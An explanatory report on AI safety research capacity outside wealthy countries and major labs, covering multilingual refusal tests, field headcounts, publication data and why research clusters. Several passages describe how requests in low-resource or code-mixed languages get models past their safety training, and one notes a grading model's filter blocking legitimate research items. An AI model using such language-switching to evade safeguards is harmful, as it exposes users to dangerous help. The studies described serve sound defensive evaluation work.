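# Building AI Safety Research Capacity Outside Wealthy Countries and Major Labs

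## What research capacity is and what AI safety research needs

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm from faults, misuse and loss of human control. Most of it happens in a few cities in a few wealthy countries, and much of it at the major labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Programmes in Africa, Latin America and Asia are now trying to build research capacity, which is the ability of people, institutions and national systems to choose, carry out, publish and continue useful research.

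### One project and its inputs

Developers train chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, such as those for help with money laundering. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot refuses as reliably in Kiswahili (also called Swahili) as in English. Kiswahili is a national and official language of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), people in the region use it in health care, education and banking. The researcher could put the same requests to the chatbot in both languages and count the refusals. Even this simple experiment requires a research question, skilled people, an experienced adviser, a model to test, compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that runs the model), data, money, and an institution that will outlast the grant.

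Several teams have done something close to this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a large version run jointly by AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks) and other government offices. Singapore led the work, Kenya was one of nine participants, and the teams tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) describes a much smaller version by one independent researcher, who gave four models running on local hardware the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali.

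Producing data for safety research takes skilled people. The joint exercise started from 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), and the teams translated all or some of them into nine other languages. Machine translation can produce a first draft, but a speaker of the language has to correct it. Native speakers who checked machine-translated Swahili prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found wrong tenses and odd word choices. "Comfort zone" had been translated as *faraja yake* instead of *starehe zake*, and "Sikh" as *Msikh*, a made-up word, instead of *Mkalasinga*. Even a correctly translated prompt can be unsuitable for another country. The joint exercise's Canadian team, which judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that a prompt about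 T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

Grading the answers also requires people who speak the language. Researchers often have a second model grade the first one's output because that costs far less than paying people. In the joint exercise, the automated and human grades disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Kiswahili was not one of the six, but the automated grader still marked an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as not a refusal. A team without a Kiswahili speaker could have reported that answer as a failed safeguard.

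An experienced adviser's contribution is harder to see, but Dahir's results illustrate it. The four models refused far more often in English than in Somali, by 40 to 93 percentage points. For three of the four, most of the Somali answers that weren't refusals were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language, so a lower refusal rate didn't necessarily mean the models were willing to help. Dahir could tell the difference because the study labelled answers as refused, complied or unclear. With only the first two labels, it would have counted a lot of gibberish as dangerous assistance. The government teams arrived at a label similar to "unclear" only after discussing awkward cases during marking. Someone who has run such tests before would probably include it from the start, while a beginner may discover the need for it after spending the annotation budget.

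An adviser would also stop a student from comparing these gaps with those in the joint exercise, which found every language within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Vij and colleagues counted acceptable answers rather than refusals, and they tested different models and languages. In their Kiswahili results, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kiswahili speaker's protection depended heavily on which model they used.

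Both studies used open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* also tested proprietary models through a public interface, where researchers see only the output, and those results describe the models as they were on the date of testing. With one small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, the study could trace how far processing in English and in Swahili diverged at each layer of the network.

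Compute need not be a large expense. Dahir's models have seven to nine billion parameters, small enough for a single high-end graphics card. The study was built almost entirely on free models, but it depended on a major lab for one step. Dahir used Claude Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to classify the 800 answers. Its safety filter hindered the research by blocking 34 of them, which Dahir then had to label by hand.

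The need for a lasting institution becomes clear after publication. Dahir keeps the models' raw answers on a local machine because some may contain harmful content. Somebody has to store such files securely for years and decide which other researchers may see them. The result also goes out of date quickly. Gemma 2, one of the two models in the joint exercise, already had a successor when the findings appeared, and a refusal test is most useful to the public if someone repeats it with each new release.

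A team also needs a research question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists safety tests that work across many languages among the field's open challenges, so a Kiswahili project would interest other researchers. But choosing a question also means choosing which harms to look for. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) puts election disinformation high among the dangers for African countries, and none of the joint exercise's five categories covers it. A Kenyan team starting from its own concerns might well have chosen different categories.

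### AI safety research and alignment

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition covers both a Kiswahili refusal test and theoretical work on machines that might one day escape human control. Casper and colleagues, who leave policy research aside, sort the technical work into four areas: assessing risks (which includes the refusal test), building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures that still occur.

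Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Measuring how often a chatbot refuses in Kiswahili is risk assessment, while retraining it to refuse in Kiswahili what it refuses in English would be alignment work. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The choice affects even a refusal test. Annotators in the joint exercise noticed that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi tended to avoid a flat "no", which speakers of those languages would find impolite. A grader looking for blunt English-style refusals would therefore mark down some good answers.

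Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Many in practice use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object that tying the field to human extinction excludes people who work on safety for other reasons. The split appears in research collaborations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies bias, fairness and accountability.

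The joint exercise covers topics on both sides of this line. Two of its five categories, privacy and intellectual property, match topics that the *International AI Safety Report* covered in 2025 and dropped in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such boundaries influence who counts as an expert and whom governments consult, so where they are drawn has practical consequences for newcomers to the field.

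### Three levels of capacity

People in global health have worked on research capacity for decades, and they usually call this work capacity strengthening. *Designing and measuring the progress and impact of health research capacity strengthening* (Bates, 2015) defines it as a "process of individual and institutional development" that leads to higher skills and a greater ability to do useful research. It operates at three levels, often at once. At the individual level it might mean putting someone through a PhD, and at the institutional level, setting up a university's system for approving and overseeing research. At the national and international level, Bates gives the example of collaboration between countries. For AI safety, one could add public research funding, shared computing facilities and a government office that reads the results.

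A research fellowship works mainly at the first level. It is a fixed-term placement, often paid and often only a few months long, in which someone carries out a project under a mentor. Suppose a fellowship trains a graduate in Nairobi to run the Kiswahili test. During the fellowship, the graduate has a mentor, an income and perhaps some compute. Afterwards, the mentor moves on to the next group. The graduate still knows how to write paired prompts and spot a bad label, but when a new model comes out, there may be no money for annotators, no server, no finance office able to receive a foreign grant, and no one with the authority to hold a file of harmful outputs.

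The graduate could still do what Dahir did, which is valuable because lone researchers can find things that well-funded teams have not looked for. But they struggle with work that needs other people. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another in several cases, and reviewers sometimes changed their verdict on a second look at the same answer. Results that a regulator could rely on therefore need several annotators per language, cross-checking, and repeat runs. A person without an employer can, with luck, organise all this once, but it takes an organisation to keep it going for five years or hand it to a successor.

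Bates describes how a hospital in Ghana built research capacity. In 2002 Komfo Anokye Teaching Hospital and the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine began to move a British diploma in research skills to Ghana. They also set up a research office, improved internet access and set aside money for local projects. Ghana's health ministry later took on the funding. Between four and seven years after the start, the hospital's own tutors were running the whole course, with Liverpool checking quality. Bates works at the Liverpool school, so this is a partner's account of its own project, but it suggests that the diploma survived because the hospital also acquired staff, a budget and an office. Evaluations can easily miss these institutional changes. When Bates and colleagues collected the indicators that health funders had used, they found that these focused heavily on individuals, who are easier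 to measure.

At the national level, AI has its own kind of institution, the AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues trace the idea to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, after which the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each established one. Some, including the British institute, have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. An institute gives safety researchers public-sector jobs and a direct route into government for their findings.

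An AI safety institute also gives a country a place to run tests. In the joint exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for annotators and analysed the results. Japan and Australia independently repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Kenya took part although, as of 2025, Segun and colleagues could find no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. The prompts and testing software are public, so a team in Nairobi can rerun the Kiswahili part on a newer model if it has the hardware and can pay the annotators.

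### Outside wealthy countries, outside major labs

A researcher can be on the margins of AI safety research by working outside wealthy countries or outside the major labs.

The usual measure of a country's wealth is the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies every July by gross national income per person in the previous year. "Low- and middle-income countries" are all those below the high-income threshold. The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) and apply through June 2027. The examples come from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list kept by an American pharmacy school accreditor.

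| Income group | Income per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China, Mexico, South Africa |
| High | More than $14,375 | Chile, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |

Countries in the same region can be in different income groups. Chile and Uruguay are high-income, for example, so a programme for Latin America reaches beyond low- and middle-income countries. A country can also move to a higher group without having more to spend on research. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up in 2026 largely because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% bigger than they had thought, while the deciding factor for Togo was a census that cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

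China shows most clearly why the two kinds of exclusion need separating. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*, citing Our World in Data, reports that its income per person was $14,230, $145 short of the high-income line. China is therefore formally a middle-income country, but it has major labs, including Alibaba, which made the Qwen model that Dahir tested in Somali. An Alibaba engineer works in a major lab outside the wealthy countries, and has little in common with a researcher in Malawi except that the World Bank classes neither country as high-income.

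A computer scientist at an American university has the opposite problem. The university provides a salary, colleagues and a finance office, but the newest closed models are available only through whatever interface their makers offer. Research on a model's internals therefore has to use open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues put 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability. The university also has far less compute than the companies whose models it studies.

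A researcher in Nairobi usually has both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. For the Kiswahili test, a generous grant would pay the annotators but would not give the researcher access to the closed models. If a lab opened its newest model to outside testers, the researcher could examine it properly but would still need money for the annotators.

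## Where AI safety research is done and why it clusters

AI safety research is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. It is hard to say how much of the work happens there, because the best-known headcount sorts people by organisation, not by country. Publication records list countries, but they omit work that the major labs don't publish.

### Counting people

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers: 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 were technical. McAleese searched for safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, estimated how many staff at each worked on safety, and added up the estimates. The technical list has 70 organisations, a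 few of which have closed. The largest is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI 15.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in the comments that McAleese's total measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, not how many work on AI safety. It omits professors who study only AI safety but whose departments don't use the label, and many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. The commenter put the Berkeley centre's technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10. McAleese agreed that the total is only a proxy for the size of the field. The list also overcounts in places. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's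 work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

The omissions matter most for geography. Yaodong Yang's ten-person group at Peking University is the only technical entry recognisably in a low- or middle-income country. The non-technical list adds a few Chinese organisations. Neither list has an organisation recognisably based in Africa, Latin America or India. Very few people may work on safety there, but the search evidently missed some of them. AI Safety South Africa, for example, is on neither list, but by March 2026 it was hosting fellows who study how advanced AI systems cooperate, according to the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University.

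A newer count may do better. In spring 2026 MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship programme for safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending, and it plans to publish the results. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe some of the difficulties. One person, who had funded many groups in the field, held senior positions at four organisations. The contractor had spent weeks immersed in AI safety but was not on any organisation's headcount. An incubator for young researchers put between 10% and 25% of its effort into AI risk, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count.

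### Counting papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has the best data by country. It trained a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a large collection of academic papers, and it assigns each article to every country where one of its authors works. ETO's *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024. The last column here is calculated from its totals, and "most cited" means the top 10% of safety articles from each year.

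| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Share of most-cited articles | Portion of the country's own articles among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% | 19% |

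China is a clear second, and a Chinese safety paper is about as likely as an American one to be among the most cited. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among institutions, behind Carnegie Mellon. India's output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but few of its papers are among the most cited. ETO compares papers from the same year, so their newness explains little of this gap. But citations depend partly on who knows the author, so the gap may reflect networks as much as quality. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

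These countries' shares of all AI research are very different. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that in 2025 China produced 36% of AI publications, the United States 12% and India about 10%. The United States therefore has a much larger share of safety research than of AI research overall, while the reverse is true of China and India. These figures cover different years and databases from ETO's, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it. An earlier ETO analysis, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, found that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones.

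ETO omits articles published only in Chinese, which lowers its count for China. It also uses what its *Still a drop in the bucket* calls a "very broad definition" of safety, which raises every count. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counted only technical work on the risks of the most advanced models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month, or about 180 a year, and 11 groups produced a substantial portion of them. ETO's Chinese total averages more than 1,100 a year.

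ETO's successive editions can't show whether the United States' share of AI safety research is falling, because ETO must have changed its data or its classifier between them. The previous edition, covering 2018 to 2023, attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles to American authors, or roughly 13,500. The newer one attributes 11,829 articles (21%) to them, even though it drops a year with few articles and adds one with many.

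*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, using a language model to pick out the relevant papers from their work on generative AI. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced 795 such papers and the companies 383, about a third of the total. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Because every university in the sample is American, the study can't show how safety research is distributed geographically.

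Studies of neighbouring fields find similar patterns. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Nepal, examined 692 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 48.7% had first authors in the United States. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country produces the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one country produces them all, was 0.78. This understates the inequality because the calculation covers only the 52 countries that produced any of the papers. In AI governance, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counted 84 American papers, 76 Chinese and 12 Indian in a set of 510. Safety research may not match either field exactly, but it probably isn't much more evenly spread.

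### Why the work clusters

Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* used data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, to locate the 500 most valuable AI companies. Five Bay Area cities (San Francisco, Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara) have 122 of them, and London has 19.

Some safety work can happen only inside the major labs. They have their models months before anyone else, along with the training data and records of how customers use the finished product. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that outsiders can't study how a safety method is put into a commercial model. A change that makes the model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or less accurate about facts, and only the company can see all of these effects at once.

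Living near a lab doesn't give an outsider access to any of this, though. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between the companies and the six universities, although two of them, Stanford and Berkeley, are in the Bay Area. They did notice people constantly changing jobs between the companies and the universities. A researcher gets to work on an unreleased model mainly by being hired, and living nearby improves the chance of that.

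A lab does not always bring safety research with it. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found that Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had essentially no safety teams. Safety research also depends on money from people who care about the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, started in Atlanta and moved to the Bay Area within a few years. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's largest funders, has its headquarters in San Francisco. A funder in the same city can meet a team before deciding on a grant, and some funders go on to advise or help lead the groups they support. Fellowships have set up in the same places because the mentors are there.

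Hiring also reinforces the clustering. According to MATS's interviewees, senior researchers who can supervise others are so scarce that organisations can't take on people who need much guidance. They rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor says their students are brilliant. Suppose one applicant has spent three months in Berkeley working with someone the employer knows, and another has an equally good paper and a warm letter from a professor in Nairobi. The employer can interpret the first recommendation but not the second. MATS has an interest in this finding because its own programme produces trusted recommendations, but the reasoning applies wherever supervision is scarce.

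Informal exchange also draws researchers to places where others already work. Researchers rarely write up failed experiments, so beginners learn from conversation which results nobody could reproduce and which questions senior people have quietly given up on. MATS's interviewees thought the most important and elusive skill was "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. People seem to learn it mostly by watching someone who has it.

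Visas make it harder for people abroad to join these clusters. The main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. Most companies must enter a lottery for a limited number of visas each year, while universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt. Someone abroad therefore needs a job offer to move, and the way to get one is to have worked with people already there.

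People without connections can enter the field through funded programmes that take applications from outsiders. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists such programmes, many of which don't require a PhD or previous publications. But most accept applications only briefly, once or twice a year, and someone who hasn't heard about them from a friend can easily miss the deadline.

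### The case for concentration

None of this shows that clustering is bad. If a dollar or an hour of mentoring produces more safety in Berkeley than in Bogotá, people who care about preventing disasters should want it spent there. The case for clustering has four parts: researchers do better work in dense networks, mentors are scarce, time may be short, and talented people can move.

Economists have tested the claim about density in other fields, with mixed results. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that American inventors produce more patents in larger clusters. He tested this using the decline of Kodak in Rochester, New York. As the company and the local cluster shrank, the productivity of inventors in the city who had nothing to do with Kodak or photography fell by about a fifth relative to inventors elsewhere.

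The results for academic scientists are less favourable to clusters. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied German physicists, chemists and mathematicians whose colleagues the Nazi government dismissed in 1933. Those who remained didn't become measurably less productive, even when the dismissed colleagues were excellent. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. But the loss depended more on how close their research topics were to those of the scientist who died than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

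AI safety is partly industrial and partly academic, so it's unclear which of these results applies. Work that depends on a company's models and engineers probably resembles that of Moretti's inventors. Theory and experiments on open-weight models are more like academic science, where a good collaborator on another continent may be more useful than an average one nearby. The country data don't show a simple advantage of size either. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant correlation between how many papers on AI bias a country produces and how often other researchers cite them. The median American paper had 13 citations, compared with 21 for Canada and 19 for Austria. However, national figures are only a rough proxy for clusters, and the Bay Area might do much better than the American median.

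The argument that mentors are scarce is stronger. *Quality Matters* (2010), another of Waldinger's studies of the dismissals, found that doctoral students suffered badly when their departments lost good professors, even though established colleagues did not. Beginners seem to need senior people in a way that established researchers don't. MATS's interviewees also said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so mentoring a novice far away takes time from a more promising novice nearby.

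The shortage of mentors is a good reason to ration their time, but a weaker reason to keep everyone in one city. Fellows at AI Safety South Africa work in South Africa with support from mentors at the Stanford AI Lab and Google DeepMind. Remote mentoring still draws on the same small pool of people, which grows only if some of those they train become mentors themselves. If mentors always work with whoever is nearest, most mentors will continue to be in the same two places.

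How much that matters depends on how soon AI systems become dangerous. The hospital in Ghana described earlier took between four and seven years to reach the point where its own tutors could run a research course without British teachers. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can reasonably decide that an institution founded today will mature too late, and fund existing teams instead. That argument should be much less persuasive to anyone who expects the problem to last for decades. Even if time is short, though, some projects can be done soon enough. A Kiswahili refusal test can produce results within months, and the people best able to grade the answers already live in East Africa.

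Short timelines also weaken the case for training large numbers of beginners anywhere. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years, as AI systems take over that work. They expect to need more people who can judge which experiments are worth running. A new programme that mainly trains people to carry out other researchers' plans, whether in Lagos or London, could find that its graduates struggle to get jobs.

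The last claim is that the best candidates can simply move. Many do, and their leaving has both costs and benefits for their home countries. The evidence on how freely AI researchers can move is mixed. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found in September 2026 that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to the Indian news site ThePrint's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Some researchers may have stayed home because they found good jobs there, so the fall doesn't show that visas kept them out. Still, a plan that relies on talent coming to the Bay Area looks riskier than it did a decade ago.

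### What concentration costs

Even with open borders, a field would miss people who never got far enough to apply. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed secondary-school contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad into adulthood. Among those with equal scores, contestants from poorer countries were less likely to become productive mathematicians, even though their ability was on public record by the age of eighteen. AI safety has no comparable exam, and its employers rely on recommendations from people they know, so it probably misses more people, though nobody knows how many more because they don't appear in any data.

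A second drawback of clustering is shared blind spots. *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, an account of a Brookings Institution report on American AI clusters, lists groupthink and geographic bias among the dangers. If most people in safety research read the same drafts, go to the same parties and apply to the same funders, they may come to share a sense of which risks are serious.

Researchers keep closely to their own circles, as the split between AI safety and AI ethics shows. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their collaboration network, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83% to 91%, so a small group of people accounts for much of the collaboration between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from both fields by how they engage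 with the other field. It classified 95.4% as barely engaging with the other field, and only 59 papers were classified as serious attempts to connect the two.

These studies measure intellectual distance, not geography. Safety and ethics researchers could ignore each other just as much if they were spread across many countries. Shrestha and colleagues come closer to the question of geography, finding that American first authors wrote 58.3% of the papers on general fairness methods. All other parts of the field take definitions and tests from this work, so assumptions made in one country can spread to medical or legal applications everywhere. Their earlier work on Nepali culture found forms of bias that evaluation methods developed elsewhere may not capture. This is a plausible example of a blind spot, but it doesn't show how common such blind spots are.

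The most serious drawback may be that the field depends on the companies whose products it studies. These companies hire its researchers, decide who gets access to their models, and choose which results to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and use in medicine or finance, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The difference was large on misinformation, where the universities had 53 papers and the companies had 8, after adjusting for shared authorship. Google DeepMind's published output also dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was holding back research for competitive reasons.

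A researcher whose friends and former students work at the same few companies, and whose next employer is likely to be one of them, has reasons to soften criticism of those companies. Strauss and colleagues didn't test whether such ties have this effect, and some of the sharpest criticism of the labs comes from people who used to work there. Moving away from San Francisco doesn't guarantee independence. If a researcher in Nairobi tests a closed model using free credits from its maker, the company can withdraw them at any time.

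## Safety problems that researchers elsewhere are placed to study

When few people outside the main centres do safety research, the field can overlook problems that people in those centres rarely encounter. The best-measured of these problems involve language, as in the Kiswahili and Somali refusal tests described earlier.

### Why safety training in English may not carry over

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages, both mostly in English. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, then learns from examples of good and bad answers, including refusals. Models represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so some of what they learn about refusing in English also works in Swahili, though less well. The model may not detect that a Swahili request is harmful, may detect the harm but still not refuse, or may be too poor at Swahili to give any sensible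 answer.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to separate the first two explanations in three small open-weight models. Inside a model, each request becomes a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests in ten widely used languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction, *v*, that runs from harmless to harmful. Any new request has a harmfulness score, *s* = *h* · *v*, which measures how far it lies along that direction.

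The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, which have little text online, often even when the model failed to refuse. But harmful requests scored lower in those languages, so fewer reached the level that normally goes with a refusal. Raising the score artificially restored many of the refusals, though not all. The information needed to refuse was therefore often present in the models but didn't lead to a refusal.

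Aziz and colleagues addressed this problem by resetting the threshold for each language with only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Afterwards, the models refused harmful requests 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 points for two earlier methods. A native speaker could check 64 examples in a day.

Models may fail on mixed-language speech for a different reason. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes evidence that when a sentence mixes languages such as Hindi and English, a model's attention shifts from words such as "violence" to harmless fragments around them. It also reports that when developers correct a model's facts in English, the correction often does not apply in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

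Local developers can create safety gaps of their own. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that training a model on a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even if all the new text is harmless. An African team that adapts an open-weight model to Hausa therefore has to test the model's safeguards again.

### How large the gaps are

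Two other studies measured the gap in African languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open-weight and commercial models with plain harmful requests. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to score how safely models handled harmful and harmless requests. The table lists their results alongside those of Aziz and colleagues and Dahir's Somali test.

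| Study | Models | Languages compared | Sample | English or widely used languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 3 small open-weight models | 10 widely used, 6 with little online text | 572 requests per language | 87.9% refused | 43.9% refused |
| Akinode and colleagues | 16 models | English, 6 African | 543 requests per language | 78.1% refused | 62.7% refused |
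| Dahir | 4 small open-weight models | English, Somali | 100 requests per language | 83% to 100% refused | 5% to 60% refused |
| Azime and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna (commercial) | English, 10 African | 2,500 answers | Safety score 98.8 | Safety score 96.7 |
| Azime and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | English, 10 African | 2,500 answers | Safety score 76.0 | Safety score 32.2 |

The gap is much larger in small open-weight models than in the best commercial ones, and it has narrowed over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused 17.8% of Akinode and colleagues' requests in African languages, GPT-4o refused 60.7% and GPT-5.2 refused 83.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna's near-perfect score should be treated with some caution because the automated grader was another OpenAI model. But many people won't be using the best commercial model. Dahir notes that developers build small open-weight models into apps and cheap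 online services for African and diaspora users.

As in Dahir's Somali test, the drop in refusals came mostly from confused answers rather than dangerous help. Across the 16 models Akinode and colleagues tested, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in African languages, while answers that missed the point rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests, and Llama gave helpful answers to 2% of them and Qwen to none. Tests on models that can barely hold a conversation in Somali provide little evidence about how well safety training transfers. When Gemma and Qwen answered harmful Somali requests intelligibly, they refused about 86% of the time.

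The protection that comes from models misunderstanding harmful requests may not last. On one set of Amharic requests, xAI's Grok-4.3 misunderstood far less often than the older Grok-3, but the share of harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Some models already give harmful answers more often in African languages than in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, gave them to 32.6% of requests in African languages and 13.9% in English.

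Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reports that a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. English isn't always the safest language. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found that both models protected privacy less well in English than in the best-performing other language, with gaps of about 8 and 14 percentage points.

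The evidence on mixing languages is less consistent. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% when they mixed languages, with rates above 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most models scored below 50% at detecting harm in Indian languages written in Roman letters and mixed with English. Yet Akinode and colleagues found that adding English to African-language requests mainly helped the models understand them. Harmful answers went up for some combinations of model and language and down for others.

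*Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, reports a much smaller figure, with the safety filter ShieldGemma rating only 2.13% of prompts "unsafe" in English but "safe" in mixed language. But the filter passed more than 90% of the prompts in either form, so few correct warnings could disappear when the language changed. The 69% figure should not be generalized to all mixed speech, which is how people talk in much of Africa and South Asia.

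### What native speakers know

Machine translation can do part of this work. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research on toxic language which found that, for most poorly covered languages, translating a text into English and classifying the translation worked better than using a multilingual classifier on the original. Translation helps least when the harm depends on something other than the words themselves.

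Lemofouet and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described toxic local products to Hausa users as safe. Suppose one such product is a rat poison that market traders sell under a harmless-sounding nickname, and a user asks whether it is safe to store with food. The model politely answers yes in decent Hausa. A refusal test would count answering as correct behaviour because the question is innocent. A translation program would render the nickname literally, so the English version would read like ordinary household advice. A toxicity filter would find no insults or threats, and an automated grader that doesn't recognise the nickname would also pass the answer. A person who has shopped in that market would see at once that the advice could kill someone, and could add the poison's other nicknames to the next test.

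A Hausa speaker who grew up in London might never have heard the nickname, so the test needs someone who knows the place as well as the language.

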